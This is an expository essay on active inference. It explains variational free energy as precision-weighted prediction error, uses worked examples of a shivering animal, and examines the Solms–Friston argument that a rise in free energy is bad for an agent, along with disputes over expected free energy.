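# Free energy as average prediction error, and why its increase is held to be bad for an agent

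## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Active inference is a theory in neuroscience and theoretical biology that treats perception, learning and action as ways of reducing one quantity, variational free energy. Free energy measures how badly an agent's model of the world and of its own body fits what the agent observes. It is a measure from information theory, not the energy in food or fuel. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has developed the theory since 2005. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, later worked with him to extend it to feeling.

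Solms, Friston and others have built a further claim on that theory, in two parts. The first is that free energy tracks the misfit between an agent's model and its observations. The second is that an increase in free energy is bad for the agent, judged by the agent's own needs, because it signals a threat to the conditions that keep the agent alive. Someone could accept the first part exactly as Friston defines it and still doubt that misfit harms anybody. Even a good experiment showing that brains compute prediction errors would therefore not support the second part.

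### A mammal at 37 °C

A mammal's core temperature has to stay within a narrow range. *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018) gives the human range as 36.5 to 37.5 °C. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within the limits that permit life. A variable's set point, which Solms and Friston call its "settling point", is the value the body keeps it near, about 37 °C for human core temperature.

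The animal must infer its core temperature from the noisy signals of temperature-sensitive nerve cells, so the temperature is called a hidden state. In active inference, the animal does this with a generative model, a set of probabilities linking hidden states to the observations they would produce. For example, if the core is at 37 °C, the sensors will most likely fire in one way, and at 39 °C in another. The model also assigns probabilities to the hidden states themselves before any signal arrives. In this vocabulary, to "expect" or "believe" something is to have a model that gives it a high probability, which does not require thinking about it. Solms and Friston take beliefs in this sense to be probability distributions that correspond to physical states of the brain.

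Solms and Friston's distinctive step is to write the set point into the model as one of these expectations, so that a preferred state is one the system expects to occupy. The mammal's model assigns a high probability to 37 °C and a very low one to 41 °C. They hold that the animal inherits this expectation with its body rather than learning it from experience.

Suppose now that the animal lies in the sun until its core reaches 39 °C. The difference between the incoming signals and the ones the model predicted is a prediction error. The error is weighted by its precision, the inverse of the variance that the model assigns to the signal, so an error from a steady sensor counts for much more than one from an erratic sensor. The observation also has a surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which is higher for less probable observations. Solms (2019), in *The Hard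 Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, warns against confusing this technical quantity with the feeling of being surprised. A sleeping animal can accumulate a great deal of surprise without any such feeling.

Surprise is hard to compute exactly because doing so requires weighing every possible cause of the signals. Free energy is a computable substitute that is never smaller than surprise, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on surprise. Under simple assumptions about noise, and apart from a term for precision, free energy reduces to squared prediction error weighted by precision. This is why it is often described as summed or average prediction error.

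The animal can reduce the misfit in two ways. It can revise its beliefs, raising its estimate of its temperature from 37 to 39 °C to agree with the signals. This is perception, or learning when the model itself changes over a longer period. The animal can also act, by sweating or walking into the shade, so that the signals come to match the model.

An animal can often remove prediction error about sights and sounds by revising its estimate, as when a shape that looked like a dog turns out to be a bush. This isn't enough for temperature, because once the animal has concluded that it is at 39 °C, its estimate fits the signals but still conflicts with its fixed expectation of 37 °C. Solms and Friston ask the reader to imagine the consequences of adjusting the preferred core temperature to suit circumstances. An animal that did so would have no prediction error, but it would soon die. The animal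 therefore has to act to cool down, first through reflexes such as sweating and then, when sweating reaches its limit, by doing something voluntary, such as moving to cooler surroundings.

To choose an action, an agent has to score outcomes that have not happened yet. Expected free energy does this by combining how far an action's likely results depart from the preferred ones with how much uncertainty the action would leave. Moving to a familiar patch of shade, for example, does well on both measures.

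The last term is valence, the positive or negative character of a feeling. Joffily and Coricelli (2013) note in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* that emotion researchers also apply the word to the events that set off emotions and to the faces and gestures that express them. Solms and Friston propose that an animal feels movement away from a set point as unpleasant and movement back towards it as pleasant, and that the feeling stops once the animal reaches the set point. On this account, a mammal that stays at 37 °C all day has no particular feeling about its temperature, while a badly overheated one wading into a cool river may feel pleasure even though its temperature is still dangerous.

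### From statistics to feeling

Variational free energy began as an aid to calculation. Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) traces it to the physicist Richard Feynman, who introduced it to solve difficult integrals in quantum physics. Researchers in statistics and machine learning then used it for problems like the mammal's, where one has to infer unobserved causes from data and the exact answer takes too much computation. Hinton and Zemel's *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy* derived an objective for training autoencoders, which are neural networks that convert an input into a code and then reconstruct the input from the code. The aim was to minimise the total information needed to describe the code and the reconstruction error. Neal and Hinton's *A View of the EM Algorithm* showed that a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables increases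 a function resembling negative free energy, by alternately adjusting the model's parameters and the distribution over the unobserved variables. In this setting, a high free energy meant that a model, or the inference drawn from it, matched the data poorly, and implied no harm to an agent.

Friston brought free energy into the study of the brain. In *A theory of cortical responses*, Friston (2005) proposed that the cortex responds to a stimulus by minimising the free energy that the stimulus induces, and so finds the stimulus's most likely cause. Learning, he proposed, changes the connections between neurons to minimise free energy averaged over all the stimuli the brain encounters. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, describes the framework as an extension of Rao and Ballard's predictive coding, a model in which higher levels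 of the brain send predictions down and lower levels send prediction errors back up. In the 2005 theory, which was about perception and learning, errors were to be corrected, but the perceiver's survival did not depend on them.

The argument began to address survival when it began to address action. As Friston later summarised the reasoning, living things last only if they keep to a limited range of states. The long-run average of surprise is entropy, which measures how widely a system's states disperse. A system that does not minimise free energy does not limit this dispersion and so cannot go on existing. Living systems must therefore minimise free energy. In 2013 Friston conceded that this was somewhat tautological and reversed the argument. He now argued that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided that its behaviour settles into stable long-run averages and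 that it has a boundary called a Markov blanket. This is a set of states through which all influence between the system's inside and outside must pass. The surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket, but a candle flame cannot have one because the flow of gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. Friston called his argument a heuristic proof and accompanied it with a simulated "primordial soup" of simple interacting units.

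This widened the theory from brains to self-maintaining systems in general, which creates a problem for the claim about value. An observer can describe anything with a suitable boundary as *appearing* to minimise free energy, but whether the system has something at stake is a separate question. Quillette's *What Lies Beneath* (2023) quotes Solms explaining Friston's view that crystals, cells and brains are all manifestations of a single self-preserving mechanism and differ in complexity. Few people would think that things can go badly for a crystal, so either the claim about value excludes crystals or it needs to include something beyond minimising free energy.

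The idea that feelings are related to survival is older than the free energy account. Solms credits the neurologist Antonio Damasio, writing in 1994, with the view that pleasant and unpleasant feelings register improving and deteriorating chances of survival and reproduction. Free energy offered a candidate for the quantity that such feelings might register.

Joffily and Coricelli formally connected valence to free energy by defining it as the negative rate of change of free energy. Valence is positive while free energy falls, negative while it rises, and neutral while it stays constant, even at a high level. They also considered whether the change is speeding up or slowing down, which let them define hope, fear, happiness and unhappiness, with relief and disappointment at the turning points. In their scheme, valence sets how fast the agent learns. When observations increasingly violate expectations,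 the world has probably changed and recent evidence should count for more. The definition applies at every level of an agent's model, not only to bodily needs, so a run of misheard words could produce negative valence just as falling blood sugar could.

In a 2018 paper, Solms and Friston proposed that affect, the general term for feeling, arises when an organism registers its own free energy, with signals from inside the body taking priority. They wrote that an expected increase in free energy "just is 'bad'" from the perspective of a self-organising system, and an expected decrease "just is 'good'". In 2019 Solms restated this in terms of uncertainty about a biological need instead of free energy. He then wrote a book about the theory, *The Hidden Spring* (2021). In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Before Returning to the Cortex*, he describes valence as "our feelings about what is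 biologically 'good' and 'bad' for us".

The quantity linked to feeling has changed from paper to paper. Joffily and Coricelli use the current change in free energy, Solms and Friston use the change the system expects, and Solms (2019) uses uncertainty. Solms considers these closely related because he equates expected free energy with uncertainty about the consequences of an action. But they need not change together. For example, a mammal whose temperature is rising as it walks a familiar path to a nearby river has a growing prediction error but very little uncertainty about what to do. An experiment that links feeling to one of these quantities therefore does not show that feeling is linked to the others.

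### Bad for the agent, unpleasant, morally bad

Something can be bad for an agent, feel bad to it, or be morally bad, and these three senses are easily confused. "Good" has the same three senses. Solms and Friston put both words in quotation marks, but that does not show which sense they mean.

Harm and feeling can occur separately. Solms calls blood pressure regulation a "clinically notorious" example of homeostasis without consciousness, and a person can live for years with dangerously high blood pressure and feel nothing. A vaccination, by contrast, hurts but does the patient good. The theory allows for this separation. Solms and Friston use the word "proto-mental" for the basic mechanism of self-maintenance, before anything has been added to explain feeling, and Solms says he does not think that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living creatures are. In his view, feeling becomes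 useful when reflexes are not enough, as when a complex organism faces a situation that its model did not predict and has to choose which need to meet. The claim about value could therefore be true of a bacterium that feels nothing, and it could be true of people even if Solms is wrong about how feeling arises.

Being good for an agent is also different from being morally good. Solms writes of a "biological ethic" according to which survival is "good", but this describes how evolution has organised living things. It gives a host no reason to feed its tapeworm, even though being fed is good for the tapeworm. To conclude what anyone ought to do, we also need a premise about whose good counts and how much, and that premise can't be derived from measurements of free energy.

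Whether a rise in free energy is bad for an agent is partly a conceptual question. It depends on whether "bad for" means anything more than "lowers the chances of survival", and on whether the standard belongs to the agent or to the person describing it. The rest can be tested, because researchers know from physiology where the limits of temperature or blood sugar lie. They can check whether free energy, computed from a stated model, rises as an animal nears those limits and stays low while it is safe. Simulations are useful for this because the programmer sets the conditions that kill the agent and can check free energy against them.

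In people, the most direct evidence on whether a rise in free energy feels bad is what they report. Experimenters can vary how far events depart from what someone expects and ask how each one felt. Solms relies more on clinical evidence from patients who describe their feelings while surgeons stimulate structures deep in the brain, from drugs that alter mood by acting on chemical systems that originate in the brainstem, and from injuries that abolish consciousness or leave it in place. Animals and children born without a cerebral cortex cannot report their feelings, so observers have to infer them from smiling, crying and signs of preference, which is less secure. Simulations contribute least, because if a programmer defines valence as falling free energy, the simulated agent's valence will follow its free energy whether or not real feelings do.

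## How free energy is defined, and in what sense it is an average error

Variational free energy depends on what the agent has observed, on its generative model, and on what it currently believes about the hidden states behind the observation. Let o stand for the observation, s for the hidden state, p(o, s) for the probability that the model assigns to both together, and q(s) for the agent's beliefs about the state. The definition is

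F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula is easier to interpret after splitting p(o, s) into two factors. There are two ways to do this, and *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) works through both in an appendix. One uses the fact that the probability of the observation and the state together equals the probability of the observation times the probability of the state given the observation. Putting this into the definition gives

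F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The first term is surprise. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the exact posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the observation under the agent's own model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so F equals surprise when they match and is higher when they don't.

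The agent can calculate F without knowing either surprise or the exact posterior. It tries beliefs of a convenient mathematical form and keeps the one that gives the lowest F, as *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains.

The other split uses the probability of the state times the probability of the observation given the state:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

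Now the divergence, called complexity, compares the agent's beliefs with its prior, the probabilities it gave the states before the observation. The term after the minus sign, called accuracy, is higher when the states the agent believes in make the observation probable. Low free energy therefore requires beliefs that account for the observation without moving far from the prior. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that the complexity term reduces the risk of overfitting, which here means reading too much into a single observation. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, treat the same divergence as a penalty for changing one's mind and use it to model confirmation bias. They think revising a belief also uses physical energy in the brain, but they say it is unclear how much this contributes to people's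 reluctance to change their minds.

Free energy can also be written in a third way, as the average of −ln p(o, s) minus the entropy, or spread, of the agent's beliefs. The name comes from this version, in which −ln p(o, s) plays the part of energy, because free energy in physics also has the form of an energy minus an entropy.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy* calls F an error measure, comparable to the squared difference between two numbers, and adds that one could design many other measures with the same minimum. So the fact that exact Bayesian beliefs minimise F does not show that F is the right scale for how bad it is to be some distance from that minimum. Anyone who wants to use F in that way needs a further reason.

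### A shivering animal

Suppose an animal's model has two hidden states, warm and cold, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The animal observes only whether it is shivering. According to the model, it shivers with probability 0.1 when warm and 0.8 when cold.

The animal shivers. Under its model, the total probability of this is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the surprise is −ln 0.17, or 1.772 nats. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is cold is now 0.08 / 0.17, about 0.47. The table gives the free energy for three beliefs the animal might hold. Inaccuracy is accuracy with its sign reversed.

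| Belief that it is cold | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Divergence from exact posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the prior) | 0 | 2.095 | 0.323 | 2.095 |
| 0.47 (the exact posterior) | 0.448 | 1.324 | 0 | 1.772 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 2.303 | 0.223 | 0.754 | 2.526 |

In each row, free energy equals complexity plus inaccuracy, and also equals the divergence plus the surprise of 1.772 nats. An animal that ignores the shivering has zero complexity, but its beliefs account for the shivering badly. Exact updating adds 0.448 nats of complexity but removes 0.771 nats of inaccuracy. An animal that becomes certain it is cold accounts for the shivering best, but it has the highest free energy of the three because one bout of shivering isn't enough evidence for certainty.

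Exact updating lowers free energy by 0.323 nats, from 2.095 to 1.772. The surprise stays at 1.772 throughout and the animal is no warmer. As long as its model stays the same, no further change of belief can help, and only a different observation will bring free energy down. If the animal finds a sunny spot and stops shivering, the surprise is −ln 0.83, or 0.186 nats. (An animal that came to expect cold nine times in ten could shiver with a surprise of only 0.315, but a fixed set point rules this out.)

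Free energy depends on the state of the body only through what the agent observes, so it can track danger only if the observations do. In the example, a drug that stopped the shivering without warming the animal would also lower the surprise to 0.186. The animal would then put the probability of being cold at about 0.02, even though it was still just as cold.

### Errors, precision and negative values

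Nobody can subtract "not shivering" from "shivering" to get an error of a certain size. For quantities such as temperature this is possible, and Solms gives a formula for free energy in these terms:

F = ½(e·ω·e − log ω)

Here e is the prediction error and ω is its precision. The formula comes from assuming that the model predicts a sensor reading with a Gaussian distribution centred on the predicted value, with variance 1/ω. The negative logarithm of the distribution's density at the actual reading is then ½(ωe² − ln ω) plus a constant of about 0.919. Solms's formula omits the constant, which does not affect when free energy rises or falls.

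If the sensors report 35 °C and the model predicts 37 °C, the error is 2 °C. Its sign doesn't matter because the formula squares it. If the precision is 1, free energy is ½(4 − 0) = 2. If the precision is 0.25, free energy is ½(1 + 1.386), or about 1.19. Free energy is two-fifths lower in the second case because the animal trusts the signal less, even though its body is just as cold.

The same thing happens under Solms's own equation for precision, in which ω changes at a rate of ½(1/ω − e²). If the error stays at 2 and precision starts at 1, precision falls to 0.25 and stops there, because that value minimizes free energy for an error of this size. The −log ω term prevents precision from falling indefinitely by making free energy rise again at lower values, to about 1.60 at a precision of 0.05. The agent can therefore reduce the free energy of a persistent error by giving its sensors less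 weight, but it can't eliminate that free energy by ignoring them altogether.

In Solms's equations, action and belief both change in proportion to ω times e. As the precision ω falls from 1 to 0.25, this product falls from 2 to 0.5, so the animal's push to correct the cold drops to a quarter of its original strength even as free energy falls. Solms gives priority to signals about bodily needs, which would protect an animal from learning to disregard the cold. But this priority is an additional assumption about which precisions can change, since the equations treat them all alike.

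Solms's formula has a single error, the difference between a signal and its prediction. If that were the only error, the animal could remove it by concluding that it is at 35 °C. The set point adds a second error, the difference between the animal's estimate and 37 °C. With a precision of 1 for both, an estimate of 35 °C or 37 °C gives a free energy of 2, because one error is 0 and the other is 2. The best estimate is 36 °C, which makes both errors 1 and the free energy 1. Revising the estimate therefore halves the free energy, and the animal can remove the rest only by warming up. Complexity appears here as a prediction error, the distance between the estimate and what the model expected in advance.

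Free energy can also be negative. An error of 0.1 °C with a precision of 100 gives ½(1 − 4.605), about −1.80. This is possible because a bell curve's height is a probability density, which can be much higher than 1 if the curve is narrow, and the negative logarithm of a number above 1 is negative. Free energy can't be negative in the shivering example because it is calculated there from probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

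The height of the curve also depends on the units. If the animal's error of 2 °C is rewritten as 20 tenths of a degree, the precision becomes 0.01 instead of 1, and free energy rises from 2 to about 4.30, even though the animal and its sensor are unchanged. A free energy of zero therefore has no special meaning for a quantity like temperature. Only differences in free energy are meaningful, and only if the units stay the same.

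### Three different averages

"Average" in "average prediction error" can refer to three different operations, and most confusion about the phrase comes from mixing them up.

The average in the definition is over the agent's beliefs at one moment. When the shivering animal's beliefs stay at the prior, its free energy of 2.095 nats is a weighted average of how badly shivering fits being warm (2.303 nats, weighted 90%) and how badly it fits being cold (0.223 nats, weighted 10%). If the animal is cold, 90% of the weight is on a state it isn't in.

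Free energy also combines errors across sensory channels, as a weighted sum rather than an average. An animal has sensors in its skin, its core and elsewhere, and each contributes half its squared error, weighted by its precision or, as Bogacz puts it, divided by the variance of its noise. Leaving aside the log terms, a core sensor with an error of 2 and a precision of 1 contributes 2 to free energy, and a skin sensor with the same error and a precision of 0.25 contributes 0.5. If a third sensor with an error of 1 and a precision of 1 adds another 0.5, free energy rises from 2.5 to 3, although the mean per sensor falls from 1.25 to 1.

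The last average is over time. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) defines entropy as the expected, or average, surprise of a distribution. In the shivering model this is 0.17 × 1.772 + 0.83 × 0.186, or 0.456 nats. This equals the animal's long-run average surprise if the animal shivers 17% of the time. If it lives somewhere colder and shivers half the time, its average surprise is 0.979 nats, although the entropy of its actual states is only 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.286 nats measures how wrong the model is about the frequencies. So Friston's statement that long-run average surprise is entropy holds only if the model's probabilities match how often things occur.

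A long-run average is a sensible target for learning, and *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* describes learning as something that should progressively reduce average surprise. The average is less useful for identifying when things are going badly. An animal that shivers through one night has the same average as one that shivers for the same total time in scattered minutes over a year. A theory in which an *increase* in free energy is bad, or in which feeling tracks that change, therefore needs the value at each moment.

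"Average prediction error" is close to an accurate description of free energy if the noise is Gaussian, the precisions don't change, and a single best estimate adequately summarizes the agent's beliefs. Even then, "error" has to mean squared error, "average" has to mean a precision-weighted sum, and the distance between the estimate and the prior has to count as one of the errors. Under these conditions, any reduction in this sum reduces free energy by the same amount.

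The phrase "average prediction error" mostly leaves out uncertainty. Once precision can change, free energy can fall while the error stays the same, as it did in the cold animal. Free energy also depends on how widely an agent spreads its beliefs, which a single best estimate does not show. The Gaussian form is also an approximation in most real cases, and *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential* notes that it can be inaccurate when the peak of a distribution lies away from most of its probability.

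### Scoring actions in advance

Expected free energy, the score for outcomes that have not happened yet, has several definitions. A common one, for a plan of action π, is

G(π) = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

It resembles the definition of F, but the average is now over future observations as well as hidden states. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) stresses this difference when explaining the name. The beliefs q(s | π) are those the agent holds before making the observations. The distribution p̃ gives high probability to what the agent prefers, which need not be what it would otherwise predict.

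Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide expected free energy into risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is the divergence between the states the agent predicts under a plan and the states it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Novelty, which they subtract, is how much the agent would learn about the fixed parameters of its model by following the plan, and is zero when nothing is left to learn about them.

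The shivering animal can use the first two. In this example, it prefers to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and it can move into the sun, stay where it is or lie down in the snow.

| Action | Chance of being cold | Risk over states | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move into the sun | 0.1 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Stay put | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.413 | 0.924 |
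| Lie in the snow | 1.0 | 2.303 | 0.500 | 2.803 |

The sun has the lowest score, so the animal should go there. Solms equates expected free energy with uncertainty about the consequences of an action, but an animal that lies down in the snow is certain that it will be cold. The snow's score is high almost entirely because of risk. Solms adds that the agent should also bring about familiar, preferred states, and the formula needs this second part because a score based on uncertainty alone would make the snow look attractive.

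### Whether expected free energy follows from free energy

The usual argument for deriving an organism's rule for choosing actions from the principle that it minimises free energy is a reductio, which Millidge and colleagues set out before criticising. An agent's choices depend on its prior beliefs about which plans it will follow. If the agent did not believe that it would choose plans that minimise free energy in the future, it would choose other plans, and would then not be an agent that minimises free energy. Because the future is uncertain, it must minimise *expected* free energy.

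Millidge and colleagues reply that G isn't the only formula that could represent free energy in the future, and they think another has a better claim. To get this formula, which they call the free energy of the future, they take the definition of F, make it depend on a plan and average it over the predicted observations, changing nothing else. Like F, it contains the agent's beliefs after each possible observation, whereas G contains the agent's beliefs beforehand. G equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, which is the amount by which the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state.

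The subtraction greatly changes an agent's behaviour. An agent that minimises G looks for information, which is one of the main attractions of active inference, because engineers often have to add an exploration term to other systems by hand. Millidge and colleagues show that the free energy of the future can be split so that information gain has a plus sign, and they conclude that an agent minimising it would explore as little as possible. The split is slightly less decisive than it looks, because the remaining terms of the two formulas also differ. But the subtraction is simple algebra, and it supports their main point that G favours information-seeking by construction, not as a consequence of minimising free energy.

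Another problem is that, while lowering F lowers an upper bound on surprise, G is normally *below* the surprise the agent expects relative to its preferences, so lowering G doesn't force that surprise down. For the animal moving into the sun, the expected surprise is 0.456 nats and the expected information gain is 0.113, so G is 0.343. Millidge and colleagues allow that G can be above the expected surprise when the agent's beliefs are poor approximations, and that their conclusions might differ in continuous time. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) presents expected free energy as an upper bound on surprise, but for a system approaching a long-run steady state, with the steady-state distribution in place of the preferences. The two results concern different set-ups, so the second doesn't refute the first.

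Taken literally, Solms and Friston's "expected increase in free energy" is a forecast that F will go up, which is closer to the free energy of the future than to G. The forecast F and G can move in opposite directions. An animal about to investigate a strange noise may expect to revise its beliefs a good deal, which adds complexity and so raises the F it forecasts but lowers G.

Millidge and colleagues propose a different score, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, taken over states and observations together. This score still encourages exploration because it has the same information-gain term as G. It also becomes ordinary F once an observation has arrived, so an agent could use one formula for both perception and planning, which it can't do with G. In the most popular version of active inference, perception and action minimise two different free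 energies. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy* argues that this separation is a design choice and does not follow from the mathematics of variational inference.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues found a further difficulty in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The literature contains four formulations of expected free energy and no agreed definition from which to derive them. The table above shows risk measured over states. Risk can also be measured over observations, by comparing how often the animal predicts that it will shiver with how often it would prefer to. This changes the score for staying put from 0.924 to 0.624 and the score for the snow from 2.803 to 1.455, but the ranking of the three actions stays the same in this example. The other two formulations divide the score into information gain and preference, or into entropy and energy.

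Champion and colleagues tried each version of risk as the starting definition. They can recover all four formulations from risk over observations, some of them as upper limits, but nobody has given a rigorous reason for starting there. Starting from risk over states can be justified by assuming that the agent will eventually reach its preferred states, but they can recover only two of the four formulations that way.

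The derivations also restrict what an agent can prefer. Suppose a sensor with two readings reports the true state 60% of the time, and the agent would like to see the "warm" reading 80% of the time. Champion and colleagues show that no preference over states corresponds to this preference over readings, because the equations would require one state to have a probability of 2 and the other a probability of −1. Even an agent that was always warm would see the "warm" reading only 60% of the time. They stress that programs using either kind of preference work perfectly well, and that the problem is in translating between them.

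Friston and others have tried to supply the missing foundation from physics by deriving expected free energy from the probabilities of a system's possible paths through time. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* takes its formula from this work. According to Champion and colleagues, the four formulations become equal under this derivation, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuation, in which observations reveal states without loss. Ambiguity is then close to zero, so the ambiguity term is redundant. An animal with noisy temperature sensors is not such a system, so the question remains open for it.

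The newest approach keeps F and changes the model. Nuijten and colleagues add "epistemic priors", extra factors that make a plan more probable if, for instance, it leaves a wide range of states open or leads to states with predictable observations. They prove that minimising F for the enlarged model amounts to minimising the average of G plus a complexity term. They tested this on three tasks, including a T-shaped maze where the agent can visit a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward, and report that the added priors were enough to produce information-seeking behaviour.

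This shows that planning with G can be written as minimising F. It is weaker evidence that an agent which minimises F must plan with G, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to give that result. Without those priors, an agent would have no reason to visit the cue for the information alone. The priors also depend on the agent's current beliefs. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy* had made the same objection to earlier versions of G, arguing that it is unclear what minimisation achieves if the target changes whenever the beliefs do. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) acknowledges that the proof gives no explicit procedure for finding the minimum, and supplies one. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning their models. It finds that choosing actions properly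 as each state arises requires another correction, to cancel the advantage that F gives to acting at random.

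## The argument from survival to good and bad

Variational free energy depends only on probabilities, and its formula has no term for what is good or bad for the agent. To connect the two, Solms and Friston rely on an argument about survival, which they spread over several papers. Its steps are:

1. A living thing persists only while it stays within a narrow range of states.
2. Its generative model gives a high probability to what it observes within that range.
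3. Observations that come from outside the range therefore have a high surprise.
4. Free energy is never lower than surprise.
5. So a sustained rise in free energy signals danger to the agent.
6. Survival is good for the agent.
7. So a sustained rise in free energy is bad for the agent.

Few people would dispute step 1 for temperature, oxygen or blood sugar, although the range can move a little. In *Mark Solms, Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022), a transcript of two talks, a listener asks about exercise, a mild stress that leaves the body stronger. Solms replies that the body can extend its range within narrow limits, as when divers learn to hold their breath for longer. Step 5 therefore has to be limited to a *sustained* rise, since a runner's body leaves its resting state for an hour and benefits from it.

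Natural selection could explain step 2. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, suggest that it may select among models much as a statistician does, by keeping those that fit the evidence best. A lineage of mammals that expected a core temperature of 45 °C, and acted to reach it, would have left no descendants. (An animal could also avoid surprise by sitting in a dark room, which is a reason to doubt that expected states are always good ones.)

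Step 3 is about observations, but danger depends on what happens to the body. Friston and colleagues say that keeping sensory states within a narrow range keeps the hidden states within one only if the senses reflect them accurately, which they sometimes don't. For example, the body detects suffocation mainly through rising carbon dioxide, so someone breathing pure nitrogen can pass out without feeling short of air. An agent can therefore be in great danger with no rise in free energy.

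Step 4 supports step 5 only if the gap between free energy and surprise stays small. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, so low free energy guarantees low surprise. But free energy can rise while surprise stays the same.

There is also a gap between steps 5 and 7. Something that signals danger need not be bad in itself, as a smoke alarm shows. The earlier steps imply only that a rise in free energy is bad *news* for the agent. This may be enough for Solms, since in the talks he explains an unpleasant feeling as the message "This predicts my demise!"

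### Where value enters

The first five steps describe how living things work, and step 6 introduces value. In his 2019 paper, Solms lists three things that a system needs to resist being dispersed: a boundary, a way to register the outside forces that would disperse it, and a way to counteract them. Such a system has to monitor its own state to last. Solms calls this monitoring "inherently value-laden" because of the "biological ethic" that survival is good. He then adds that free energy minimisation formalises this imperative, so the mathematics expresses a value he has already assumed.

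Solms and Friston likewise base affect on "the belief that survival is valuable". In their technical vocabulary, a belief is a probability distribution, and assigning a high probability to an animal's survival does not make survival good for the animal.

Solms also writes that rising uncertainty about a biological need "just is" bad from the organism's first-person perspective. The text fits better if this is a conclusion that depends on the biological ethic than if it is a definition of "bad", because Solms calls the rise an "existential crisis", and a threat to an organism's existence is bad for it only if existing is good for it. If the claim were a definition, nobody could find it to be false, but it would also give no information about harm.

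Step 6 is reasonable in most cases, since an animal has to be alive for almost anything else to go well for it. But evolution is a poor basis for it, because survival and reproduction can conflict. In the 2022 talks, Solms says that what is good is to survive "(and, as it happens, to reproduce)". In many species of octopus, the female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. She has done well if judged by the number of her descendants, but she has failed to persist, which is what step 1 is about.

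Solms could answer that the octopus's model also predicts that she will guard her eggs, so leaving them would raise her free energy. He and Friston include lust and care among the basic feelings that come with inherited predictions about what to do. But step 1 would then no longer explain where the prediction comes from, and the argument would concern what is good for her offspring instead of what is good for her. The argument is therefore stronger for needs such as water, oxygen and warmth, which an agent must meet to survive.

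### Value as log evidence

Friston, Adams and Montague do without a separate premise about survival. They define the value of an observation as the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model:

V(o) = ln p(o)

Statisticians call this log evidence, because a model gains support when it assigns a high probability to what happens. Value in this sense is surprise with its sign reversed. In the earlier example of the shivering animal, shivering has a value of −1.772 and not shivering has a value of −0.186. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so value is never lower than negative free energy. An agent that reduces its free energy therefore raises the minimum its value can have.

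They criticise reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. They think its explanation of behaviour is circular, because it defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They replace reward with prior beliefs about the states that the agent will occupy. The agent then avoids low-reward states because it finds them surprising. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, ask whether reward is necessary to explain adaptive behaviour, and they too conclude that prior beliefs about the path an agent will take can replace optimal plans.

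Friston and colleagues demonstrate the replacement on a standard problem in which a car must park partway up a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb there directly, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The simulated car had no reward, only a prior belief that it would finish at the parking place with zero velocity. The simulation allowed 1,024 combinations of position and velocity. Over 16 time steps, the car first moved away from the parking place, then gathered speed and reached it.

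The belief did what a reward would have done, but the programmers had to choose it. If they had made the car expect to finish on the valley floor, the valley floor would have had the high value. Neither that place nor the one they chose is good for the car. For an organism, evolution takes the place of the programmer, and *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain* uses the link between average surprise and entropy to explain why evidence should then count as fitness or value. A brain that maximises evidence also resists being dispersed. This explains why organisms that last tend to have high log evidence, but it doesn't explain why lasting is good for them, which is the claim in step 6.

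*Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* explicitly states the missing condition, which is that we associate the agent's prior preferences with value or utility. Expected log evidence then becomes extrinsic value, the practical worth of an outcome as opposed to the information it brings.

Friston and colleagues also cite the complete class theorem, which makes identifying value with log evidence look optional. According to the theorem, any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs, and more than one combination can produce the same decisions. For example, a deer that avoids a water hole may think an attack is likely and moderately bad, or unlikely and terrible. Friston and colleagues deal with this by moving all the costs into the beliefs. That is a legitimate way to describe the deer, but a description that keeps beliefs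 and costs separate would predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't show that value *is* log evidence.

### Hunger, thirst and fatigue

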